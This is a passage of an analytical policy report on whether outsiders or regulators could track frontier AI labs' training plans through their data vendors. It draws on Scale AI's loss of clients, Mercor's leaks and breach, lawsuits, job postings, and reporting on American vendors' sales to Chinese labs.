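The closest thing to a stated purpose came from OpenAI. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI had been looking for more specialized data than Scale could provide, to support increasingly advanced models. The Bloomberg article connects this to OpenAI's move into reasoning models and agents that carry out tasks with little human input. That reading is reasonable, but OpenAI was already selling agents openly by June 2025, so an overseer would have learned nothing from it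 that wasn't in OpenAI's product announcements.

### Why clients feared a new owner

Reuters reported that customers often share proprietary data and prototype products with Scale so that its workers can label them. An order for help with legal reasoning in Japanese, for example, also shows a vendor where the lab's model is weak and what the lab plans to work on next. Labs could tolerate this while Scale belonged to its founders and investors, who gained by serving every lab. Once Meta owned 49%, the information was highly valuable to an owner that competed with those labs.

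Five people who spoke to Reuters described a worry that Meta might learn its rivals' research priorities and technical plans. This could happen without any change to a contract.

Scale's assurances dealt with part of the problem. Meta's stake had no votes, so Meta could not order Scale to hand over files, and separate storage made an accidental leak less likely. Concerns about Wang were harder to settle. He had run Scale since 2016, could be expected to know a lot about what its largest clients were buying, and was now building a competing model at Meta. Lennon and Levinson pointed out that he was still bound to protect confidential information, but clients had no way to check whether he was keeping what he remembered out of his new job. Recusal covers future board papers, not what he already knew. The prepaid work also gave Scale a reason to keep Meta happy that no policy could remove.

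Fear of Meta may not have started the departures, though. Three of Reuters' sources said that Google had been spreading its data work across more suppliers for over a year, and OpenAI said much the same of itself. The deal drew attention to these moves and seems to have sped them up.

Google's decision to leave Scale also meant that more people learned about its spending. Usually only a few people at the lab and the vendor know a contract's size. To move $200 million of work, Google had to approach several of Scale's rivals at once, and Scale's salespeople, investors and contractors could all see the effects. Some of these people had something to gain by talking. Reuters doesn't say who its sources were, but the rivals it quoted by name welcomed the change. Jonathan Siddharth, Turing's chief executive, said neutrality was now essential for a vendor. Labelbox expected to "probably generate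 hundreds of millions of new revenue" by the end of the year, and Garrett Lord of Handshake said demand had tripled overnight. None of the three named a lab that had brought them work.

Scale's contractors gave better evidence because they described what they could see. Several told Business Insider that their dashboards were empty or showed far fewer projects, and one who had worked on Google-related tasks said that the work might have stopped almost completely. They did not know Google's intentions, so their accounts support Reuters' reporting without depending on the same sources.

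### The conflicting accounts of OpenAI

In under a week, the public heard that OpenAI had decided months earlier to pull back from Scale, then that it was staying, and then that it was leaving after all. The spokesperson said OpenAI was leaving because it had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that Scale was not the best fit.

The accounts can be reconciled. A company that is phasing out a supplier still works with it for a while, and Friar may have been describing the present, or sending a friendly signal to the many small vendors OpenAI also buys from. But someone listening in Paris would have concluded that OpenAI was staying, and five days later that was wrong. The anonymous insiders' account was closer to the company's eventual position than its finance chief's on-the-record statement, so an overseer who gave more weight to the more senior speaker would have been misled.

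In all three versions, OpenAI was a paying client of Scale in June 2025. The versions differ on whether it would remain one, and on when and why it had begun to leave. The leaks were dependable evidence that the relationship existed. But the OpenAI case shows the risk of acting on the first report, even an official one, when an overseer wants to know whether orders are rising or falling, or whether the buyer has switched because it needs a new kind of data.

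The other claims from that week have held up unevenly. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed what Reuters' sources had said about the company, and contractors' accounts backed the reports about Google and xAI. No comparable evidence confirmed the claim about Microsoft. Semafor's article was right about Meta's half share, but its account of Wang's job was out of date within two days.

### Scale after its clients left

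In July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and ended work with 500 contractors. Jason Droege blamed shifts in demand (Jackson, 2025, *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*). But in September he said that the company had grown every month since the deal, and that its applications business, which builds AI tools for governments and companies, was bringing in $200 million to $300 million (Axios, 2025, *Scale AI's Jason Droege*). Scale had just announced a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $100 million, after an earlier $99 million Army deal.

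In November, Scale's chief financial officer, Dennis Cinelli, went further, saying that the company was "still in business with all our customers" and worked with all the major AI labs, though he would not name any (*Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky*, 2025, Newsio's repost of a CNBC report). At the time, Scale's website listed Meta as a client but not OpenAI, Google or xAI.

Scale's revenue either recovered or never fell very far. After interviewing Droege, Heath (2026) reported in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* that 2025 had been Scale's best year and that the company had reached a $1 billion run rate.

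These figures don't prove that the big clients stayed. Revenue could have grown every month since June even if it fell sharply in June. Subtracting Droege's estimate for applications from the $1 billion run rate leaves $700 million to $800 million for data, but this can't be compared directly with the $870 million for 2024, which also included applications. Meta had also paid for future work. If its orders replaced Google's, Scale's total revenue would look much the same, so an overseer watching a vendor's revenue could miss the loss of its largest customer.

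Scale has since leaned further towards applications. In July 2026 it named Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that the company expected applications to overtake data within 18 months. In its announcement, Scale AI (2026) claimed to underpin model development at "many of the major frontier labs". It also identified Wang as chairman of the board, though a year earlier it had been reassuring clients that he would be like any outside director.

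Scale AI's home page, *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions*, claimed in August 2026 that the company powers 90% of the world's leading builders of generative AI models. Meta was the only frontier lab it named. If Google, OpenAI and xAI had all left permanently, the claim could be true only if Scale counted at least 30 leading builders. More likely, some of the three had returned or never fully left, or the figure includes past clients, but the page doesn't specify which.

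Another list of clients appeared in October 2026 in Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*, a French report on five complaints that the privacy group noyb and its partners filed in four European countries. The complaints concern the tracking of workers on Outlier, the platform through which Scale gives tasks to more than 900,000 contributors. The report says that these contributors work for Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government. It gives no dates for that work, so the list may only repeat what was widely believed in 2025. Scale called the claims in the complaints unfounded and inaccurate, but the reply that Clubic quotes is about privacy and does not mention the client list.

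In December 2026, deSouza spoke of deepening Scale's work with the world's leading AI labs but didn't name them (Scale AI, *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer*, 2026). Eighteen months after the deal, outsiders can be confident that Google was paying Scale about $150 million a year in 2024, but they don't know whether it still pays Scale anything.

In June 2026, Meta drafted elite engineers from a 6,500-person unit to label data, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). So the one lab that owned half a vendor, and had paid it in advance, was also producing training data with its own staff. Someone who could see all of Meta's orders at Scale would not have seen that work.

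### Could an overseer count on it happening again?

The leaks depended on an unusual kind of deal, in which a frontier lab bought a stake in a supplier that its rivals were using. Microsoft and Google had recently made legally similar deals with Inflection AI and Character.AI, hiring each startup's founder and paying its investors without taking the company over. But those startups made their own chatbots and did not hold the training plans of the buyer's competitors, so there were no alarmed clients to leave. Mercor's purchases of Sepal AI and Deeptune were deals between vendors, which worry a lab much less than a rival owning part of its supplier.

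Another such deal could well happen, since data is expensive and labs like to secure their supply, but an overseer can't choose when. A change in the vendor's ownership triggered the press reports about its clients, and that change had no connection with what any client was training. A lab could have started a forbidden project in 2024 and finished it before June 2025 without the press reporting anything about it.

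The leaks also came mainly from departures, so they were more likely to reveal clients that were leaving. Reuters named four clients besides Meta. Anthropic was not among them, although Clubic later listed it as one. Anthropic may have become a client afterwards, Clubic may have been mistaken, or Anthropic may have been a client in June 2025 that stayed and gave nobody a reason to mention it. The last possibility is a problem for monitoring, because a developer with something to hide would behave in the same way. Such a developer would also be less newsworthy than Google. Five people talked to Reuters about one of the world's largest companies leaving a famous startup, but a small lab that quietly moved a $5 million order would probably not interest sources or reporters.

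Such an episode tells an overseer about the recent past, and the clients' departures put that information out of date. Reuters' sources said that the structure of data-labelling contracts would let Google move quickly. Some of OpenAI's work went to Mercor, according to one person who spoke to Bloomberg, but nobody reported where Google's $200 million went. Knowing that Google had been Scale's largest client did little to help an overseer find its next order.

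Foody told Reuters that many AI labs now wanted to hire data labellers in-house to keep their data secure. He had an interest in saying so, because Mercor also sells the recruiting technology they would need.

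## Other ways outsiders learn who buys from whom

Reporters learned names and rough sums when clients left Scale in June 2025, but those departures followed a lab's purchase of about half of the vendor, which an overseer can't count on happening again. Clients also become known when vendors raise money, advertise, sue each other or win government contracts, or when their files leak. To judge whether a lab was training an autonomous agent, an overseer would want to know who placed an order, how much it cost and what the tasks involved while training was still under way.

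### Leaked investor documents

Reporters saw Mercor documents in July 2026. According to The Information, Mercor had told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as two newer labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. A small lab's choice of data vendor rarely makes news, so the leak revealed buyers that the reporting on Scale would probably have missed.

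The published findings don't include how much each of the five named labs paid or what it ordered. Mercor took about $559 million from makers of foundation models in the first half of 2026. If the five labs had paid all of it, the average would be $112 million each, but OpenAI, for example, might have paid $300 million and Reflection $5 million. The findings came out within weeks of the end of that period, when the earliest orders in the total were already six months old.

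The five labs almost certainly bought from Mercor, because lying to investors about customers can lead to fraud charges. But a company raising money chooses names that will impress investors, and it might list a famous lab after one small pilot. It gains nothing by listing a client that would worry people, so the list is poor evidence about labs that aren't on it.

An overseer also has to wait for a vendor to seek funding and for someone to leak the documents. Surge AI grew on its founder's savings, so it has had much less reason than Mercor to show its accounts to outsiders.

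### Client lists, announcements and benchmarks

Vendors name clients on their websites and in sales material, but a well-known client's name can stay there after the contract ends. On 3 September, Combs (2025) reported in *Scale AI versus Mercor* that Scale's listed clients included Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, although OpenAI had confirmed 11 weeks earlier that it was ending its work with Scale. By November, OpenAI was no longer on Scale's website. An overseer who saved the list every week would have caught the change but dated OpenAI's departure months too late.

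Executives tend to announce totals without naming customers. Foody wrote on X in July 2026 that Mercor's run rate had doubled in four months. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* attributes part of the growth to ordinary businesses and to software companies that were developing their own models. The article doesn't name those software companies, which an overseer would want to identify because new model developers are the hardest to track.

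Vendors describe their work more freely when they don't name the client. Turing's case studies, for example, describe its tasks in detail without identifying the lab that paid. Published benchmarks don't identify clients either. Mercor's APEX benchmark tests models on work from fields such as law, banking and medicine, which shows what kinds of expert Mercor can recruit. But Mercor can run the test on any lab's model, so a lab's inclusion in the results doesn't show that it is a customer.

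### Scale's lawsuit against Mercor

On 3 September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale manager who had joined Mercor the month before. Scale alleged that Ling copied more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor (Claims Journal, 2025). According to the suit, many of the documents concerned one large customer, and Ling approached that customer for Mercor before he left Scale. Surya Midha, a co-founder of Mercor, replied that the company had never opened the files and had offered to have Ling destroy them.

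Scale's lawyers called the customer only "Customer A" in their 28-page complaint. Combs writes that they accused Mercor of hiring Ling to expand its relationship with the customer, so Customer A was presumably already buying from both companies. The lawyers said only that the account would be worth millions to Mercor.

An overseer would have at least three plausible candidates for the customer. OpenAI is the most obvious, because Bloomberg had reported that it turned to Mercor as it left Scale. But Google was also moving work away from Scale, and Combs cites reports that Meta had begun using Scale's competitors despite its investment. All of this rests on one side's allegations, and Scale had an interest in making the customer sound important.

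Scale sued within weeks of the events, so this was one of the faster disclosures. But vendors bring such cases to protect their secrets, which can include a customer's identity. Later filings sometimes reveal more, although courts often let companies black out commercial details, and many cases settle before then. At most, the complaint could give an overseer a lead. An agency with the power to demand documents would know that Customer A existed and which two companies to ask.

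### Government contract records

US federal agencies have to publish most of their contracts. The public database USAspending.gov lists each contract's agency, supplier and amount, with a short description of the work. Scale's government business, such as its Defense Department contract worth up to $100 million, is therefore easier to follow than its business with Google.

These are official records, but an "up to" figure is the most the department may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. Classified contracts don't appear in the database, and Defense Department entries usually become public about 90 days late.

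The larger problem is that government contract records cover only the government's own purchases. They don't include Google's $150 million a year in spending at Scale. The Scale purchases they do include may be for its applications instead of training data. An overseer could use these records to monitor a state's own AI projects, but would learn almost nothing from them about a private lab's suppliers.

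### What job advertisements can show

Companies have to describe the work when they recruit engineers, so their job postings can contain clues about their equipment, products and customers. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) looked for such clues in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, a study for Epoch AI published on 24 June 2026. It covers postings from six Chinese developers as of 23 June: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba.

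The clearest finding was about chips. ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up its language models using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which is strong evidence that it was still running models on Nvidia chips. Another ByteDance posting gave priority to applicants who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. Moonshot and DeepSeek advertised for people to buy or run data centres.

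Some inferences from job postings can be checked against financial reports. MiniMax had 16 postings in San Francisco and others in ten more places outside mainland China, and it reported earning 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad. Z.ai, which recruited less internationally, earned 9.8% of its revenue abroad.

The postings contain no quantities, so Wu and colleagues could not tell how much of each company's computing had moved to Chinese chips. Their results also depend on how they counted. American labs asked for 3.9 more years of experience than Chinese ones on average, but the gap is only 2.1 years among postings that state a number of years.

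Missing postings are even harder to interpret. The study found no MiniMax postings for work on coding agents, although the company had been selling a model for coding and agent work since 2025. It also found no mention of Chinese labs renting computing power abroad. The labs may not do this, or they may leave it out of job descriptions.

The study found no data vendors, and repeating it would probably not find many. Employers have to name Nvidia in job advertisements for engineers who tune software for its chips, because the work requires skills specific to Nvidia, but an engineer can train a model on Mercor's tasks without knowing anything about Mercor. A lab might advertise for someone to manage its data suppliers, which would confirm that it buys from outside without identifying the sellers. Mercor's own postings for finance specialists show that some client wants finance tasks, but not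 which one.

Job postings can still help answer the overseer's underlying question. Five of the six companies were hiring for coding or coding agents, and DeepSeek wanted an engineer to build an "agent harness", the software that connects a model to its tools. None had a reason to hide that work, but a lab training a forbidden agent could write a vaguer advertisement or recruit privately.

### Contractors and their working files

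The contractors who described xAI's stalled Xylophone project in 2025 knew who their client was, but not all contractors do. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, citing New York Magazine, reports that Mercor keeps its recruits "fully in the dark" about whose AI they are training. If one of these recruits names a lab, they may be guessing from the style of the model's answers.

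Contractors' working files are better evidence than their recollections. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale was managing work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports 85 documents totaling thousands of pages, including instructions and training data. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google's projects.

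This is the only case here that linked named private labs to the content of their orders. An overseer reading such files could see whether contractors were rating a chatbot's replies or building long tasks with software tools. However, the account doesn't cover what the labs paid, and it's unclear how old the documents were. Some were also editable, so an outsider could have changed them.

Vendors normally close an opening like this once a reporter finds it. A steadier approach would be for an overseer's own staff to sign up as contractors. On a platform as large as Scale's Outlier, a few more people would hardly stand out. They would see real tasks, but only those the platform assigned them, and often they wouldn't learn the client's name.

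### The breach at Mercor

Hackers broke into the systems of Mercor, an AI startup, in late March 2026. Within days, Nolan (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers. Reports that the hackers had also taken information about clients' projects were unconfirmed, so the public learned about these relationships mainly from press coverage and the clients' reactions.

Meta reacted most visibly to the breach at Mercor. It paused its contracts with the company within days, reportedly because it feared that the breach had exposed how it develops its models (Kannegieter, *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*). A Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). This publicly confirmed that Meta, Scale's largest shareholder, was also buying from one of Scale's main rivals, which monitoring Scale alone would not have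 revealed.

As with Scale, the client that stopped buying, in this case Meta, revealed more than the clients that stayed. Anthropic declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond, according to a press report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In July, Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reported that both were still customers and that Meta's suspension was indefinite.

Coverage of the breach also shows how claims can get stronger as they are repeated. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) appeared under a headline saying that the breach had "cost" Mercor its business with Meta, although a suspended contract can resume. The article names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers but not Meta. The list that Mercor gave investors also omits Meta, which is consistent with the reported suspension.

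An overseer can't rely on data breaches, and using stolen files would raise legal problems. But a breach can prompt a client to confirm a relationship it would otherwise keep quiet.

### Monitoring or occasional glimpses?

| Route | Main case | Content | Delay | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor documents | Mercor, 2026 | Five labs' names; total sales to model makers | Weeks to months | Good for labs on the list, poor for others |
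| Client lists | Scale, 2025 | Names only | Lists can be months out of date | Weak on whether a client is still buying |
| Case studies and benchmarks | Turing, Mercor | Types of task; no client | Usually unknown | Good on what a vendor can make |
| Lawsuits | Scale against Mercor, 2025 | One large client, unnamed | Weeks | One side's allegations |
| Government contracts | Scale and the Defense Department, 2025 | Client, maximum value, short description | Days to about three months | High, but only for government buyers |
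| Job advertisements | Six Chinese developers, 2026 | Chips, products and sales plans; no data vendors | Days | Good for what appears, poor for what doesn't |
| Contractors and their files | Scale, 2025 | Three clients' names; instructions and training data | Unknown | Good when documents support the account |
| Breaches | Mercor, 2026 | Names and one client's pause | Days to weeks | Good once the client confirms |

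These routes give outsiders only occasional, partial information. No case revealed the client, price and subject of a private lab's order all at once. Combining the cases doesn't fill the gaps, because the details come from different deals. The task instructions came from Scale's files in 2025, while the best sales figures came from Mercor a year later and combined all its model-making clients.

An overseer could check job advertisements, client lists and contract databases every week but would learn little from them about what private labs order. The more informative disclosures depended on a leak, a mistake or a crime, and most concerned labs that were already well known. Reporters can find buyers that would rather stay hidden, as Forbes and ChinaTalk did in 2026 when they traced American vendors' sales to Chinese labs, but they choose their own targets and publish when they are ready.

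These glimpses would be more useful to an overseer that already received regular reports from the labs. If a law had required each lab to list its data vendors, an inspector could have compared the lists with Mercor's investor documents in July 2026 and required any of the five labs that had left Mercor out to explain why. A lab that neither Mercor nor the press had mentioned would still have passed that check.

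## American vendors' sales to Chinese labs

In August 2026 Forbes reported that American data vendors were selling training material to China's largest AI companies. Three months later ChinaTalk published a longer list of sellers. In both cases the journalists picked a group of buyers and looked for their suppliers, much as an overseer would, without relying on a takeover or a data breach. Their results are therefore the best available evidence of what an outsider can learn about this market by investigating it. Forbidden purchases would be harder to find. No American rule prohibited these sales, so nobody risked prosecution by talking about them.

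### The Forbes investigation

Anna Tong's 5 August article for Forbes on American vendors' sales to Chinese labs drew on documents and interviews with people in the trade. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, an account of the article in the Bosnian edition, Forbes BiH, names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as sellers, and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance as buyers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* says Tong's evidence included communications that suggested a purchase arrangement between Mercor and an Alibaba employee. Forbes did not identify what Alibaba was buying.

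*The $500M Side Door*, an account of the investigation in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, reports that AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers and that Chinese labs supplied about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue. Mercor had hired an engagement manager for the region, and Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had travelled to China to meet lab executives. Mercor declined to comment, and AfterQuery and Surge said they do not disclose customers. None of the three denied selling to Chinese labs.

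Sales teams from the big vendors went to a machine learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet American labs, and found Chinese labs there with lists of what they wanted to buy. The most specific evidence of what a buyer wanted is Tencent's request, which covered finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Roko's Basilisk dates the meeting to August, but Forbes had published by August 5, so the conference was probably the International Conference on Machine Learning in July, which The Korea Herald's *LG says Exaone now finds new materials, picks stocks for clients* places in Seoul.

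An overseer looking for autonomous agents would notice the third item on that list immediately. But the request doesn't show that any vendor delivered the data or that Tencent trained on it. In the autumn Tencent released Hy4, an open model, and said that it had filtered exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing (staged attacks to find weaknesses in a system) out of the training data, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. If Tencent's claim is true, it may have asked only for defensive material, failed to find a seller, or used the data it bought on a different model.

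Some of the contracts were for off-the-shelf datasets, which a vendor makes once and sells to several customers. According to ChinaTalk, each additional sale costs the vendor almost nothing, so vendors want to sell a dataset to as many customers as possible before it loses value as models improve. Custom orders follow the client's instructions, so they reveal more about the client's plans than off-the-shelf orders, which show only which package the client chose from a catalogue.

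### ChinaTalk's nine vendors

ChinaTalk's inquiry, published on 11 November, named nine companies. Forbes had already named four of them, and the others were Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence varies by company, and EconoTimes points out that the list doesn't establish that all nine sold RL environments.

The evidence on Mercor is the strongest. ChinaTalk obtained data showing that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, and an anonymous source at a Chinese lab said that the lab buys from Mercor. On Surge, ChinaTalk mostly repeated reports by SemiAnalysis and Forbes linking the company to Tencent, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. ChinaTalk described its own evidence as only "possibly indicating" that Tencent was a customer. Another clue is that Surge's website advertised "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work", which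 would appeal to any lab trying to catch up with the leaders, in China or elsewhere.

Together, the two inquiries found out more about Mercor and Alibaba than outsiders did in any of the earlier cases. Forbes identified the client and found signs of a deal, and ChinaTalk identified the subject, software engineering. The price, the number of environments and the model that Alibaba trained on them are still not public. The subject also reveals little, since nearly every developer of language models now trains them to write code.

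The count of nine is a minimum. ChinaTalk says there are dozens of data vendors and new ones keep appearing, and its list was more than twice as long as the one Forbes published three months earlier. Most of the smaller vendors were absent from every list of leading vendors, and a monitor who watched only the five largest would have overlooked AfterQuery, which has the largest published sales to Chinese labs.

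### Why a lab would buy what its rivals have used

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs have reportedly bought exactly the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because the two American companies have already found out which ones work. A faulty environment can ruin a training run, so a product that a rival has already tested is safer than a new one.

The saving comes mainly from rollouts, the model's attempts at a task, which take more than 70% of RL post-training time according to a study that ChinaTalk cites. Rollout speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, while most other training depends more on how fast it can do arithmetic. Chinese chips are short of the high-bandwidth memory that rollouts need, so a Chinese lab loses more from a wasted rollout than an American one does.

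ChinaTalk doesn't put a price on the saving, but it can be roughly estimated from the $480 of computing per task that Mechanize's essay implied for 2025. At that rate, a lab that trained on 1,000 tasks and had to discard 300 as faulty would lose about $144,000. That is a small sum for a company such as Tencent, so the weeks its researchers would otherwise spend finding the faults are probably worth more than the computing.

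Exclusive contracts give American labs only partial protection. A vendor that has promised not to resell its clone of a slide program can still build a similar one for a Chinese client and avoid the mistakes it made the first time.

ChinaTalk's main worry is that coding environments also help a model find flaws that an attacker could exploit. To build these environments, vendors buy companies' code along with the record of each bug and its fix, then give the model the unrepaired version to work on. EconoTimes reports two qualifications from the same inquiry: coding work alone does not necessarily give a model cyber capabilities, and the inquiry did not establish that the reported sales covered cybersecurity or biology.

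### Where the $500 million comes from

Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Two entrepreneurs in the industry gave Forbes the figure, which they had heard from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives presumably knew what their own companies spent, but they would have been estimating for the other four labs.

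Later publications repeat the figure, which makes it look better supported than it is, but they all rely on the same two entrepreneurs. ChinaTalk's article opens with "roughly half a billion dollars" of sales. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) takes the figure from Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an American advocacy group that wants the sales restricted, and the group cites Forbes.

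The estimate covers labelling, preference ratings, expert demonstrations and ready-made datasets as well as RL environments. Forbes gave no separate amount for the environments, so the estimate can't be used to judge how much agent training the six labs were doing.

The published parts add up to less than a fifth of the total. The larger part is AfterQuery's $50 million, which ChinaTalk describes as half of the company's annual revenue. That matches Sacra's estimate of about $100 million in annual revenue. Mercor's part has to be calculated from its revenue. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and was growing fast, so at least $307 million of that came in the second quarter. Two per cent of $307 million is about $6 million a quarter, or $25 million a year. At the June run rate of $2 billion, 2% would be $40 million a year.

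| Seller | Annual sales to Chinese labs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AfterQuery | $50 million or more | Recurring revenue reported by Forbes |
| Mercor | $25 million to $40 million | 2% of second-quarter revenue, scaled to a year |
| All other American vendors | Up to $410 million to $425 million | What is left of $500 million |

Surge and Turing are the obvious candidates for the remainder, but neither has disclosed its Chinese sales. If they supplied all of it, Chinese labs would account for more than a quarter of their combined published revenue of $1.5 billion, compared with 2% at Mercor. Surge's revenue figure dates from 2024 and has probably risen. If it has doubled, the share would be about 15%, which is still high. Some of the money could have gone to the five smaller vendors on ChinaTalk's list, but most of them are probably too small to have received much.

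So either Surge does a large business in China or the $500 million is too high. The executives may have counted planned spending or payments to non-American vendors. Appen, an Australian company, has long sold to Chinese developers and was the subject of The Information's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. The published evidence supports a total of at least $75 million a year and makes several times that plausible.

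Even the full $500 million would be modest by American standards. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, put spending on data annotation at roughly $1 billion a year for each leading lab. The six Chinese labs would spend an average of about $83 million each with American vendors, a twelfth as much. They also buy from Chinese suppliers and make data themselves, so even complete monitoring of the American vendors would cover only part of what the six labs train on.

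### Did the purchases improve Chinese models?

SemiAnalysis has made the strongest claim about the effect of the purchases. According to EconoTimes, the firm thinks Moonshot and Z.ai bought environments from Surge, and it credits those purchases with much of the improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, which the two labs released in autumn 2025.

A delivery record could settle the first of the claim's two parts, but it would have to show that Surge supplied the environments before the labs finished training the two models. It would not show how the labs used the environments, because a lab can also buy one to test a model.

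The second part needs an experiment. Moonshot, for example, would train two copies of the same starting model with the same amount of computing. One copy would get Surge's tasks in its training mix, and the other would get substitutes, such as tasks Moonshot built itself. Moonshot would then test both on jobs neither had seen, and repeat the training a few times because RL results vary from run to run. Without this comparison, Surge's contribution can't be separated from that of other vendors, the labs' own tasks, or a larger computing budget.

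Another possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This happens during supervised fine-tuning, before RL. ChinaTalk reports mixed evidence on which stage matters more. Most of the gains in Mistral Large 4, a French model, came from RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from fine-tuning. One explanation ChinaTalk offers is that Chinese labs distill more. If that is true of Moonshot and Z.ai, SemiAnalysis could be wrong about the effect of the sales even if they took place.

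In a guide dated 1 September 2026, Mercor described post-training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model from Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks that its specialists had prepared. The model's success rate on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or about 54 more tasks passed. The result makes SemiAnalysis's claim more believable, because it suggests that a vendor's tasks can considerably improve a strong Chinese model. But Mercor tested its own product and reported only the scores before and after, so nobody can tell whether cheaper tasks would have worked as well. The result also doesn't show that Alibaba bought anything, since Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models and anyone can train them further.

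Moonshot and Z.ai may already know what Surge's environments were worth. 虎嗅 reports that Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to run ablations, in which they train a model with and without one ingredient and compare the results. They have blacklisted some suppliers after finding their data in disarray. Moonshot and Z.ai are therefore better placed than SemiAnalysis to judge the environments' value, but they would have little reason to publish any findings.

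Whether the products help matters much less for monitoring than for a proposed ban on the sales. A ban on useless products would achieve nothing, but an order for long office tasks suggests agent training whether or not the tasks help.

### Sales that went on for years

Scale AI walked away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, according to Roko's Basilisk, and its rivals went on selling. Scale therefore knew at least 19 months before the Forbes article that a leading Chinese lab was looking for American suppliers. If SemiAnalysis is right, Surge was also selling environments to Moonshot and Z.ai by the autumn of 2025, at least nine months before most of the public heard about the trade.

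Sales to Chinese labs in 2024 must have been much smaller than $500 million, though. Mercor's annualized revenue was only $34.6 million at the end of that year, so it could not have been selling them anything close to $25 million, and AfterQuery was an even younger company. The trade probably grew to its reported size during 2025 and the first half of 2026, as the wider market for expert-made data grew.

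Publicity does not seem to have discouraged the vendors. By November, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* had reported, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, that Mercor would open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers there, including Chinese model developers. American politicians had already objected. Representative Michael McCaul wanted the vendors to drop their Chinese clients or lose federal contracts. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* dismissed his demand and defended the trade as ordinary commerce.

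In December, founders of Mercor's competitors micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticized the company for selling training data to Chinese customers, according to RB.RU's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), a Russian account of another Forbes article. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company had Chinese clients but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue. He denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

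Foody's figure is half of the one Forbes reported in August, but the two may not conflict. Mercor's run rate had reached $3 billion by then, and 1% of that is $30 million a year. If Chinese sales had stayed near $25 million while the rest of the business grew, their share would have fallen to about 0.8%. Foody could also have been using a different period or measure of revenue. His critics had something to gain from making a larger rival look disloyal. Still, a named executive had now confirmed what Mercor had refused to discuss four months earlier.

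The journalists found all this out without any power to demand records, helped by the market's small size. Sales teams from several vendors attend the same conferences, consultants and founders hear what the Chinese labs are spending, and competitors have reasons to talk. After Forbes asked about Chinese buyers, it took four months to get from unnamed sources to a chief executive's confirmation.

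An overseer could ask the same people, but might not get such frank answers about a secret project. These buyers were famous companies making legal purchases, and were already known to be training large models. A vendor's sales staff could say much less about a small lab that bought through an intermediary or paid extra for silence.

The journalists were also slow to start asking. If they had asked Scale in 2024 which clients it had recently turned away, they could have learned that ByteDance was trying to buy American training data.

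## What a vendor can see of its client's plans

Reporters learned what Alibaba had bought from Mercor only by obtaining sales data and finding people willing to talk. A vendor that opened its files to an overseer could reveal much more, but only what it knew. The third condition for a chokepoint, that orders be informative, therefore depends on how much a client has to tell its vendor.

Accounts differ on how much vendors can see. Hovde argues that vendors who work closely with a lab during training can gain "substantial information" about its models and the capabilities it wants to improve. But when Barber and Denain asked one environment founder whether customers used his products for reinforcement learning or for finished examples, he said it would be "pretty hard to answer".

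A client has to explain what its model should do better, or the vendor can't build anything useful. After delivery, the client has no reason to explain anything. Mechanize says on its website that it builds environments and that the labs do the training.

Hovde gives no example of a vendor learning about a particular project, but at least one vendor, Mercor, knew about an agent project while it was still secret. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has since said at a Sequoia Capital event that Mercor's first big project was deep research, a type of agent that searches the web and reports what it finds. He didn't name the client, and said he could discuss the work only because it was a couple of years old and "no longer super confidential".

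### What an order shows

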